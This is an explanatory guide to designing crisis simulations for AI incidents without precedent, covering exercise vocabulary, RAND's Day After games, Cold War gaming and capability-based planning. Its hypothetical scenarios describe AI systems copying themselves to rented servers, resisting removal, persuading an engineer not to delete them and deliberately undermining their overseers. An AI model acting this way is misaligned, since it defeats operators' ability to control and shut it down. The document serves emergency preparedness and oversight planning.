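# Designing crisis simulations for AI incidents that have never happened

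## What a crisis simulation is and what a missing precedent takes away

A crisis simulation is an exercise in which people respond to a fictional emergency while others record their decisions. Governments, armed forces, hospitals and companies run them to train staff, find faults in a plan, or think through an event before it happens. Many simulations rehearse events with a long history, such as floods or chemical spills, but those about artificial intelligence (AI) often have no such history to draw on. An incident is unprecedented if no past case of its type is similar enough to provide an estimate of its frequency, a tested response or experienced responders. An AI system that copied itself onto servers around the world and resisted removal would be an example.

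### One session, from briefing to report

Suppose a national cyber agency invites sixteen people to a conference room for a morning. The players are officials from three ministries, a government lawyer, two engineers from an AI developer and a manager from a cloud company. A facilitator tells them that the date is next March, that nobody will be graded, and that any call to the outside world goes to the staff in the next room. She then reads out the scenario, meaning the fictional situation and assumptions that the designers fixed before play. In this scenario, a developer has discovered that an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud servers nine days ago.

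At 9:40 the officials receive an email saying that the cloud company has traced one account to a stolen payment card and that two more accounts look similar. The email is an inject, a piece of information or an event that staff introduce to players during the exercise. It comes from the events list, which gives the time of every inject and the response it should prompt. This email should prompt the players to ask who has the power to order the accounts closed. They talk about press coverage instead, so the staff use an inject they have kept in reserve, a phone call from a journalist asking which minister is in charge.

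The staff next door are the control cell. They run the exercise, release the injects and play everyone who is absent, in this case the journalist, a foreign government and two other cloud companies. When the players agree to close all three accounts at once, the control cell rules that two copies of the model stop but a third appears abroad. This is adjudication, deciding what results from the players' actions. Playing the scenario through once is called a run. After the run, everyone stays another twenty minutes to discuss what went well and badly. Two weeks later the agency circulates an after-action report, a written account of what happened and what should change. Its one corrective action, a change with an owner and a deadline, is for the justice ministry to establish by June whether any existing law lets it compel a cloud company to close an account.

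That morning's session was a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion in which nobody operated a real system. It would have been a wargame if play had continued after the ruling, with a second team choosing the model's next move. In a wargame, players' choices change what happens next, usually against an opponent. In a functional exercise, the officials would have sat at their own desks and sent the closure order through their real procedures and channels. Any of these forms may include a red team, people who play the adversary or attack a plan or scenario to find its weaknesses.

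Much of this vocabulary follows the *HSEEP Manual* (Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, 2020), which sets out the doctrine of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA calls the events list the "Master Scenario Events List" and has a separate "simulation cell" speak for absent organisations.

### What designers take from past cases

FEMA expects planners to review existing plans, risk assessments and after-action reports from earlier exercises and real incidents before they write a scenario. A sample objective in the *HSEEP Manual* shows how much planners rely on these records. Staff in the fictional Central City must issue a public alert about a hazardous-materials spill within 15 minutes of first notice, following the communications annex of the city's emergency plan. A planner could write that objective only by knowing that such spills happen, how fast a warning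 has to go out, and which annex applies.

Without a precedent, planners most obviously lack data on how often an incident happens. A planner with records of spills and dam failures can compare their frequencies and decide which to rehearse. There is no such record for advanced AI, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts' forecasts of when it will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. This is deep uncertainty, which means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on how the system works. Official risk registers handle it badly. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risks that assessors rate as less likely than once in 100,000 years. Planners who take exercise topics from such a register may never rehearse an AI emergency, but if they ignore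 it they are liable to rehearse whatever is in the news.

A past case also gives the writer a sequence of events and the timings for the events list. History can mislead here too. An influenza pandemic topped the UK risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations did not account for the asymptomatic transmission that made COVID-19 so hard to contain. But influenza at least gave planners a sequence to start from. The writer of an AI scenario has to choose whether the harm comes an hour or a year after the first warning. Nearly everything the players can do depends on that choice, including whether they have time to pass a law or only to shut systems down.

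The lack of a tested response plan changes what an exercise can measure. In a functional exercise, FEMA's evaluators watch what staff do and compare it with established plans and procedures. They would have little to compare it with if an AI system escaped its operators' control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. An evaluator therefore cannot mark players down for declaring an emergency too late. A functional exercise can still check ordinary things, such as whether a developer's night-time call reaches the duty officer, but a tabletop exercise that helps write the plan is more suitable for the rest.

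Experienced players catch mistakes in an ordinary exercise. A fire chief who has fought a refinery fire will object if the scenario has the foam arriving in five minutes, and the designers can correct it. Nobody can do that for an event that none of the players has lived through. They will probably treat it as the kind of crisis they know best, such as an intrusion for a cyber official or a negotiation for a diplomat.

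A scenario for an unprecedented incident should still be realistic. FEMA wants scenarios to be "plausible, realistic, and challenging" and has subject-matter experts vet them. Without a past case, the experts can check that a scenario is consistent and breaks no known technical limit, but not that it resembles a real incident, so a vivid scenario may pass for a realistic one.

### Degrees of novelty

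Few incidents are unprecedented in every respect. Sometimes the harm is familiar and only the cause is new. If criminals use an AI system to break into a hospital's network and encrypt its records, the hospital already knows about ransomware, its staff can work on paper, and the police know whom to call. A designer can adapt an existing ransomware exercise by changing the speed and number of the attacks.

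In other cases the harm is new but falls on an institution that already has staff, powers and routines for emergencies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that begin to coordinate without instructions and compete for resources so quickly that they exhaust energy supplies or financial liquidity before people can intervene. A stock exchange may never have dealt with such agents, but it can still halt trading, and its staff know who gives the order. The designer has to invent the agents' behaviour but can base the rest of the simulation on how the exchange already handles emergencies.

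The escaped model running on rented servers has no close precedent, and no institution is clearly responsible for dealing with it. Computer worms also copy themselves, which helps designers write the first hour of the story, but no worm has tried to persuade an engineer not to delete it. Mengesha and colleagues use this case to argue that planners can learn a good deal without a forecast by asking who would detect the escape if it happened today, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers could stop it. In an exercise with so little precedent, the most reliable finding may be that the players could not agree on who was in charge.

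These are matters of judgment, and they change as new cases occur, such as the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The main types of AI incident

Mengesha and colleagues built their scenario library around four types of incident that recur in planning for AI emergencies. One is an AI-enabled cyberattack, in which people use AI to break into or disable computer systems, or an AI system carries out the attack largely by itself. Another is an AI-enabled biological attack, in which AI helps somebody make or spread a dangerous pathogen. A third is an illegitimate concentration of power, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize or keep power they have no authority to hold, for example by replacing officials who would have refused an unlawful order.

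The remaining type is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. Definitions vary. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose wording Gruetzemacher adopts, counts only cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviews the competing definitions and proposes three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A deviation causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Players would have nothing to decide in an exercise set in the strict case, so the useful scenarios are bounded loss of control and the hours in which a deviation might turn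 into it.

Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial loss of control, in which the system deliberately undermines the people in charge of it, from accidental loss of control, which results from dependence on AI or from many systems interacting too fast for oversight. For accidental loss, he would use automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls. For adversarial loss, he would use deliberate steps that escalate from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and even power. A scenario writer who chooses between the two types has therefore largely chosen the response that players will rehearse.

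Some of the four types are more familiar to governments than others. Mengesha and colleagues rated how well a competent government could improvise a response, and found that existing institutions could absorb part of the biological and cyber scenarios but were much less ready for loss of control and concentration of power. This was a small pilot. The team did the rating itself, covered 13 of 65 government capabilities, and says it treats the results as tentative. It also found about as much variation within each type as between types, which suggests that designers can learn more from a scenario's details than from its type. In one concentration-of-power scenario, no capability was indispensable. The team thought that either its list had a gap or the problem was not an acute emergency, in which case a crisis simulation may be the wrong tool.

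### Rehearsing nuclear crises in the 1950s

Designers also had to work without a precedent in the mid-1950s, when no two nuclear powers had fought each other. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, wanted to know how a crisis between two such powers might go. The mathematician Olaf Helmer described wargaming as a substitute for experiment, since nobody could drop bombs on armies and factories to see what happened.

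*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history in the *Texas National Security Review*, reconstructs from archives the rival versions of a "Cold War Game" that RAND's mathematicians and social scientists built. The mathematicians' version had fixed rules. Players jointly managed nineteen countries with simple five-commodity economies, and a table listed the damage from a hydrogen-bomb attack, in one case the loss of half of the victim's capital and 30% of its population.

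The social scientists, led by Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier among others, dropped nearly all the rules. Teams played the American, Soviet and Western European governments and did what they judged those governments would do, though the Americans could try any strategy they thought best. Each team sent its moves in secret to referees, who could reject an unreasonable move or leak a distorted version to the other side. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of important people. The group played the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The last round took nearly all the working time of thirteen people, including three senior diplomats, for a month.

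In one play of the mathematicians' version of the game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, an invented Middle East, then occupied them both. The social scientists' version never went nuclear. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes this to the game's realism, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. That is plausible, and only two of 26 later games on the same model, played between 1958 and 1972, crossed the nuclear threshold. But RAND's two versions also differed in their players, secrecy and length, and by the paper's own account, nobody can be certain why the mathematicians' players launched so readily. The comparison does show a problem for anyone designing an AI exercise. Two capable groups in the same institute simulated the same unfought war and got opposite results, and there was no real case to show which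 was closer.

Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, claimed only modest uses for their method: education, trying out a strategy before using it in real events, and finding problems for further research. Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, a lecture by the MIT political scientist who took up RAND's approach, valued games as a laboratory for living through events that had not yet tested anyone's assumptions, but thought it the "ultimate temerity" to predict the future with them. He mentioned that Japanese planners gamed their attack on the United States in the summer of 1941 and foresaw some American proposals with great accuracy, but one success means little when we don't know how many such predictions failed.

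RAND's players had an advantage that AI exercises lack. Although the weapons were new to them, they knew the governments they represented. According to a footnote in the journal version of *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), all of them had spent time in the country whose government they played and knew many members of its ruling groups. In a loss-of-control scenario, the central actor is the AI, which is also the actor players know least.

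The economist Thomas Schelling later made the best argument for playing such events out instead of just thinking hard about them, in a 1987 essay quoted at length in *Thomas Schelling* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist. He granted that games motivate people and let them try out policies they would not yet propose in earnest, but wrote that careful analysis could in principle reach any insight gained that way. His argument for games was that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him", while another player can supply them. A veteran of early nuclear games with red, blue and control teams described a similar case in an interview for the broadcaster WGBH. The designers of one game set out to study the headquarters of the US bomber force, Strategic Air Command, because they expected the war to turn nuclear almost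 at once, but after many games nothing much had ever happened there.

Schelling's point applies to designers as well, because an events list contains only what occurred to the people who wrote it. An AI exercise in which players only answer injects will seldom produce anything the designers hadn't imagined. RAND returned to crises without precedent in the 1990s with its Day After exercises. By then, Bloomfield had described an easy way to identify surprises. Before play begins, each team writes down its goals, its reading of the situation and how it expects events to unfold, and afterwards the group compares what the teams wrote with what happened.

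## Setting the purpose and choosing the form and the players

The designer of an AI exercise should pick one aim before writing any of the scenario, although Goldhamer and Speier claimed several uses for political gaming. The length of the session, the players and the product the sponsor takes away all depend on that aim, and a session built for one aim usually serves another badly.

### Five purposes and why they conflict

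Organisers may want to find problems that nobody has listed, test a plan, train the people who would have to act, compare options, or persuade an audience. *How Can the Coast Guard Use Gaming?* (Tingstad, Wong and Savitz, 2020) uses the broader categories of analysis, training and engagement.

A facilitator who wants to find unknown problems asks a broad question and lets the players explore. According to *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, an advice article for sponsors on the defence website War on the Rocks, broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. A minister who asks how the government would cope with an escaped AI model should therefore expect a list of topics to investigate, not an answer about whether it would cope.

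Organisers can test a plan only if one already exists and staff follow it without help. If an official rings a number that went out of service last year, the evaluator records the mistake and says nothing, whereas a trainer would give him the right number and have him try again. Organisers can't test and train in the same hour, because each time the trainer helps, the evaluator loses a finding. Training also assumes that somebody knows the right response, so for an unprecedented incident trainers can teach only the familiar parts, such as whom to call, or general habits, such as deciding with poor information.

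Comparing options is the most demanding purpose for organisers. If an agency wants to know whether to close all of an escaped model's accounts at once or leave one open and watch it, several groups would have to play the same scenario with only the option changed, and the organisers should assign people to groups at random. They could not improve the scenario between runs, although organisers looking for unknown problems should. Even then, the result would depend on the control cell's guess about how the model reacts. A national security game designer warns in another War on the Rocks article that games cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform, and the same is surely true of a new way of shutting down an AI system. The agency could learn which option players find easier to agree on and carry out, but not which one works.

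Persuasion is also a legitimate aim. A minister who spends two hours of a simulation failing to establish who is in charge may remember that longer than a briefing paper. But organisers who want to persuade will choose their most striking scenario, so they cannot cite the players' alarm as evidence of danger.

An exercise's teaching and research aims can conflict, as one held in Washington in April 2025 shows. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants began with the institute's own research on AI risks. They then took roles such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government, and dealt with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI lab. The institute plans to use their ideas in its next phase of research on loss of control. This order makes sense for teaching but weakens the research, because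 people who have just heard a list of risks are likely to raise the same ones. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play about AI futures developed by researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere, has five versions for different audiences, which is one way around the problem.

The table below matches each purpose with a design that usually suits it. These are rules of thumb, and the number of players can vary widely. RAND has games for a few people and games for hundreds.

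| Purpose | Form | Length | Players | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find unknown problems | Tabletop exercise | About two hours, with many runs | Varied, and new for each run | Open questions, missing powers and tools |
| Test a plan | Functional exercise | As long as the plan takes | Whoever would be on duty | Steps that failed or ran late |
| Train people | Tabletop or functional exercise | Half a day, repeated every year | The holders of the posts | Staff who can do the task |
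| Compare options | Wargame | Half a day or more, with several runs per option | Similar groups, assigned by lot | Differences in what the groups did |
| Persuade an audience | Tabletop exercise with a strong story | Whatever the audience can spare | The people who will decide | A commitment to further work |

Some questions don't need an exercise. For example, a lawyer could work out in an afternoon whether existing law lets a ministry close a cloud account. *Getting The Most Out Of Your Wargame* cautions that if a wargame is the answer to every question, "wargames are probably being misused."

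### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND's current AI exercises are a clear example of exercises designed to find unknown problems. They adapt RAND's Day After method from the 1990s to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many people define as AI that can do every intellectual task a person can. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind them. The effects of AGI may be so large, and are so hard to foresee in detail, that the US government will probably make policy on them during crises rather than mainly in advance. It therefore helps to know beforehand what officials will wish they had ready.

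Ten to sixteen players play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. Each player represents the interests of one post but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it, and nobody has to prepare.

The session has two turns. Each begins with a briefing from a subject expert, who also takes questions. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, the players hear that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knows who is behind it. They discuss what they want to achieve, review courses of action drafted by their fictional staffs, and agree on advice for the president. In turn two, a week later in the story, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and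 are spreading through computer systems worldwide. They advise the president again and then review their advice from turn one. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what the government could have done to prevent it.

RAND sets the story 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players that anything the scenario does not mention is as it is today. This saves a lot of explanation and lets officials use what they already know about the law and other departments. Robot Insurgency was set a little sooner, with runs that began in spring 2025 and a story that opens in late 2025 or early 2026. That period is now over, so anyone reusing the scenario has to update both the AI and the politics.

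Notetakers sort the discussion under three headings. A key issue is a judgment that the players' decisions depended on, such as who was behind the attack. A capability is something the government would need to be able to do, such as analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly. A playbook is a plan worth writing in advance, such as one for finding and shutting down compromised systems. Notetakers also record needs that players imply but don't state. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from every run of a scenario and write the after-action report.

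The headings suit the purpose well, since each leads to a different kind of follow-up (research, investment or drafting). But they also bias the result, because a notetaker with a column for missing capabilities will fill it even if the group coped fairly well. The format doesn't require a list of what the government could already do.

### What two hours can and cannot do

RAND keeps the session short so that it can repeat it with many kinds of people. Rich Girven, writing for the team in late 2025, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 27 per run. RAND's web page on the series, *"Day After" AGI Games*, now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report with the same main title, covers ten runs of a scenario about an AI-generated virus, with 119 players in all.

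The short form also attracts senior people, who can rarely spare a day. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues used the Day After method in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

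RAND's format mainly sacrifices depth. With twelve players sharing two hours, each gets less than ten minutes after the briefings. A Treasury official who sees a problem with freezing payments has time to mention it but little time to work out an alternative.

The players also never find out whether their decisions would have worked. RAND writes both turns in advance, so a group that ordered a national shutdown in turn one faces the same AI agents in turn two as a group that waited. This makes the runs easier to compare, and RAND doesn't have to decide what an imaginary AI would do. But it also means that the notes only record what players wanted to do, which might not work.

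The prepared courses of action get twelve strangers talking within minutes, but Schelling's point about lists applies here too, since designers can't include options that never occurred to them. A facilitator could get round this by asking players for their own ideas before showing them the prepared ones.

Players who have not prepared get most of what they know about the AI from the briefing. If the briefing contains a mistake, running the simulation with more groups will not reveal it, because every group will reason from the same mistake.

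### Longer formats

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a longer role-play based on its report *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up their own development and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players. Adler played the AI, others played a US president and a chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable at the pace that *AI 2027* forecasts.

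*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a notice from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance about a local session, gives more of the rules. Despite the title, the session is a wargame rather than a tabletop exercise. It takes three to four hours, the story begins in January 2028, and the organisers recommend reading *AI 2027* beforehand. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

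With 30-minute turns, the Montreal group could fit in six to eight, each covering one to three months, so the story would span six months to two years. Robot Insurgency covers a week. Over two years, players can watch a race between countries develop, or see what happens after a company overrules its safety team. They learn little about the first night of an emergency, because when a turn covers two months, they don't have to find out who can be reached at 2 a.m.

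The long form has its own fixed assumption, the pace of AI progress, and players who doubt the forecast still have to play within it. The Montreal organisers say they want to build the most plausible future they can, but the Hoover Institution, which is assembling an open archive of wargames, shares Bloomfield's doubts about prediction and values wargames mainly for understanding why people choose as they do. Adler's stated aim, to help players better understand the dynamics of rapid AI development, is close to Hoover's. His title suggests that the game did this for him, though he already agreed with the organisers before playing that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want.

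The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, instead held a full-day meeting in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended. They received a background paper in advance and worked in breakout groups, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it.

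The Ottawa groups considered five possible states of AI in 2030 instead of one emergency. In the mildest, AI has barely advanced since 2025. In the most extreme, one or more superintelligent systems are beyond anyone's control. In two others, superintelligence is under human control, held by a single actor in one and by several rivals in the other. In the fifth, society depends heavily on advanced AI that falls short of human level. The groups recommended policies ranging from promoting the adoption of reliable AI to preventing anybody from building AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable.

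A group that compares five futures can ask whether a policy that helps in one would do harm in another, which a Day After group cannot do. For example, speeding up adoption looks sensible if AI stalls, but much less so if people are already handing over too many decisions to it. But nobody in the Ottawa workshop had to decide anything under time pressure, so it barely counts as a crisis simulation.

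It also took 210 player-hours (thirty people for seven hours), enough for at least seven Day After sessions at Girven's rate. It is hard to tell what the day itself added, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota drew their key messages from both the discussion and the background literature. Their main finding is that governments should prepare for a full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years, but the participants had already received that range by post.

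### Rehearsing the harm or rehearsing the blame

Two exercises can start from the same disaster and serve different purposes. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios on 9 October, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

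According to Curi, this planning includes red-teaming worst cases but is mainly meant to educate members of Congress. The executives see no chance of regulation passing now and want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to afterwards. The planners assumed that the Democrats would do well in the November midterms and then move fast against AI, despite a divided party and an economy that depends heavily on AI investment.

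An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises", and that these scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

In a rehearsal of the harm, engineers, network operators and emergency officials practise stopping the attack and getting the water running again. The work takes hours or days and should produce a better procedure. Executives, lawyers and lobbyists rehearse the blame by practising for the hearings, the lawsuits and the new laws. That takes weeks or months and produces arguments and draft bills, so a company could become very good at it without learning how to shut down its own agents.

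Curi's article is about blame and does not establish that the companies neglect the harm. It relies largely on unnamed insiders and describes no specific session. OpenAI's statement is too general to show which kind of exercise the company runs. When a company says it has rehearsed for an AI catastrophe, a regulator should ask who played and what changed afterwards.

There is also a reasonable case for rehearsing the politics. If Smith and colleagues are right that AI policy will mostly emerge from crises, governments will write important laws in a hurry, and those that have thought about them beforehand will probably write better ones. The politics and the emergency response also overlap. For example, a company's lawyers may want to withhold computer logs that the emergency team needs that night, and a designer could build a good scenario around that conflict.

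Still, they work better in separate sessions. Most people have opinions about the press but few know how to revoke a cloud account, so a mixed session will drift towards the press.

### Who should play

The purpose also limits the choice of players. A test of a plan needs the people who would carry it out, even if they know little about AI, while a search for unknown problems needs a varied group of players. According to figures from Smith and colleagues, RAND's four Robot Insurgency runs had 50 players, about a third of them current or former officials, and the mix differed greatly between runs.

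| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Eleven of the 17 officials were in the fourth run, and nine of the twelve players in the third were junior analysts. Only two of the groups had principals playing posts they knew first-hand. This matters when a discussion depends on what a department can do. A former deputy secretary may know that an order takes three days to pass legal review, while an analyst in the same role may assume that people will simply obey it.

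RAND's recruiting method also narrowed the range of participants. The team started with offices that deal closely with AI policy and added agencies whose national security duties AGI might affect. It then followed up recommendations from invitees and from RAND's own AI experts, and invited policymakers who had shown an interest in the subject. The participants included technical and non-technical people, but nearly all of them already thought AI was worth an afternoon of their time, and a real Principals Committee would probably include someone who did not.

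Players' opinions may matter as much as their jobs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first report in the series, describes six runs in which China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year and a US company then says it has got there first. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. An organiser could therefore get either recommendation by choosing the players. Asking players for their views before the session, and publishing the answers with the results, would at least let readers see how the choice of players may have affected the outcome.

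It is less clear whether experts and non-experts play differently. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), the nearest experiment, compared the choices of 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of language models, and found differences in behaviour. That is a reason not to fill empty seats with chatbots, though the models of early 2024 were much weaker than today's. Because the human players were experts, the experiment doesn't show how an experienced official differs from a bright student.

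Players in all four Robot Insurgency runs wanted to know who was behind the attack and whether more attacks would follow, so a group of mostly junior analysts raised the same main worries as a group of officials. But the facilitators had invited every group to discuss attribution, so the agreement is weaker evidence that junior players and officials respond alike. A proper test would give the same scenario to several groups of officials and several of students, and have analysts code the notes without knowing which group they came from. Even that would need many runs because, as War on the Rocks points out, human players have varied backgrounds that no experiment can adequately control. Until somebody runs such a test, organisers can reasonably use junior players to try out a scenario or list questions, but they should not treat those players' decisions as a guide to what a government would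 do.

### A design brief

A designer can put all these choices in a one-page brief and have the sponsor sign it before anyone writes an inject. Suppose the justice ministry in the earlier example reports in June that a judge can order a cloud company to close an account. The cyber agency writes a two-page procedure for getting such an order and wants to know whether the procedure works at night. The brief might read as follows.

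| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Test the account-closure procedure. |
| Question | Can the duty officer get a court order and have three cloud companies close the accounts within six hours? |
| Decision it serves | In October the agency's director will either adopt the procedure or ask ministers for new powers. |
| Form | Functional exercise. Staff use their real phones, forms and contact lists and mark every message "exercise". The companies close dummy accounts. |
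| Length | From 2 a.m. on a Saturday until the last account closes, or until 8 a.m. |
| Setting | The present, with today's laws, staff and contracts. |
| Opening situation | An AI developer reports that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented servers at three companies. |
| Behaviour of the AI | The copies keep running until the accounts close. They do not spread or react, so any delay comes from the procedure. |
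| Players | Whoever is on duty at the agency, the ministry, the court and the three companies. Nobody swaps shifts to take part. |
| Control cell | Three people, who play the developer and anyone else the players try to reach. |
| Preparation | Players have had the procedure since June. Their managers know the month of the exercise but not the night. |
| Records | One evaluator at each site logs the time of every step and gives no help. |
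| Output | A list of steps that failed or ran late, each with a corrective action. |
| Left out | Whether closing the accounts is the right strategy, how the model might resist, and what the minister tells the press. |
| Second run | A weekday afternoon in September, with different staff. |

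## Deriving scenarios without a past case

The cyber agency's brief opens with an AI model that has copied itself to rented servers. The agency could as easily have chosen a virus that escaped from an AI-run laboratory, or trading agents that emptied a bank overnight. Without past incidents to guide the choice, the agency needs another reason to rehearse one emergency over the others.

### Why likelihood is a poor guide

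Officials usually rank possible emergencies by multiplying the estimated chance of each in a given year by the damage it would cause, then prepare for whichever ranks highest. Suppose a flood has a 1% chance and would cost £1 billion, giving an expected cost of £10 million a year. An escaped AI model might cost £100 billion. If one expert puts the chance of an escape at 1% and another at 0.001%, its expected cost is either £1 billion or £1 million a year, so it ranks far above the flood or well below it depending on which expert officials ask. Averaging the two doesn't help, because nearly all of the resulting £500 million or so comes from the more worried expert's estimate.

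Experts can narrow such a gap when they have something to measure. The research group SaferAI has estimated the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks by splitting an attack into steps and giving each step a probability. It could draw on a standard catalogue of attack techniques and decades of threat intelligence. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) explain why this method fails for loss of control. There is no agreed list of steps, tests of how inclined models are to misbehave are still immature, and no such catastrophe has happened.

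Failure-rate calculations can be wrong even for hardware. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) mentions an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

A good forecast would not be enough on its own. Mengesha and colleagues point out that even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as planners wrote it, and that what a government builds for one scenario rarely works well in another, as Britain's influenza plans showed.

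### Planning around capabilities

Capability-based planning focuses on how a government would respond. Planners describe many different emergencies without ranking them and list the abilities a government might need. They then look for those that would help in most of the emergencies, or that nothing could replace in the worst ones. American defence planners have worked this way for decades, and FEMA derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, though 12 concerned terrorism. Earlier work on AI mostly used a few hand-picked scenarios. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, focused on three.

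Mengesha and colleagues wanted a broader set of scenarios, built by a rule that outsiders could inspect. They took the four incident types from the first section and gave each type three axes, with two possible values per axis.

| Type | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Concentrated or diffuse | Tangible or intangible harm | Self-improvement or none |
| Concentration of power | Intended or unintended | Legitimate or illegitimate | Autonomous or human-approved |
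| AI and biology | Intended or unintended | Legitimate or illegitimate | Concentrated or diffuse |
| AI and cyber | Intended or unintended | Concentrated or diffuse | Autonomous or human-approved |

"Concentrated" means few people or organisations run the AI or have access to it. "Legitimate" means the actor has authority to use the AI for that purpose. "Self-improvement" is short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.

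Three axes with two values each give eight combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one. Across the four types, that would make 32 scenarios, but the team's rating matrix has 28. When several ideas fitted one combination, the team kept the most severe. It also preferred emergencies with a clear trigger or tangible damage, because it is easier to tell when they begin. Both choices are sensible for crisis planning, but they leave the library with few small incidents or slow declines.

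A capability, in this method, is a function paired with a target. "Contain" paired with "deployment", for example, means cutting off an AI system that people are already using. The team listed 65 such pairs. For each pair and each scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
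- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it, because nothing realistic could replace it?

The rater then scores the response from 1 to 3 on effectiveness and on externalities, the harm that the response itself causes. An effectiveness score of 1 means the response is no better than doing nothing, and a 3 means it changes the course of the crisis. An externalities score of 1 means the response takes only money and effort, and a 3 means it does damage that lasts for years or falls on people who were hardly at risk.

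Timing affects all of these answers, so raters divide the scenario into moments. They look for the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about the need and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target. They score effectiveness, necessity and externalities as of that moment. This stops raters from crediting the government with an order that only someone who had read the whole scenario would give.

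Finally, a decision rule turns the ratings into priorities. Each capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule.

| Decision rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 |
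| Worst-case | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2, scenario threatens human existence |

No probability appears anywhere. A government that trusts its forecasts can add weights to the scenarios, but it then has to defend them.

### What the pilot found

Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions met the condition in only 4% of scenarios. Cutting off a deployed AI system scored highest under that rule, at 32%. Coordination seems to help in most emergencies but rarely to resolve them.

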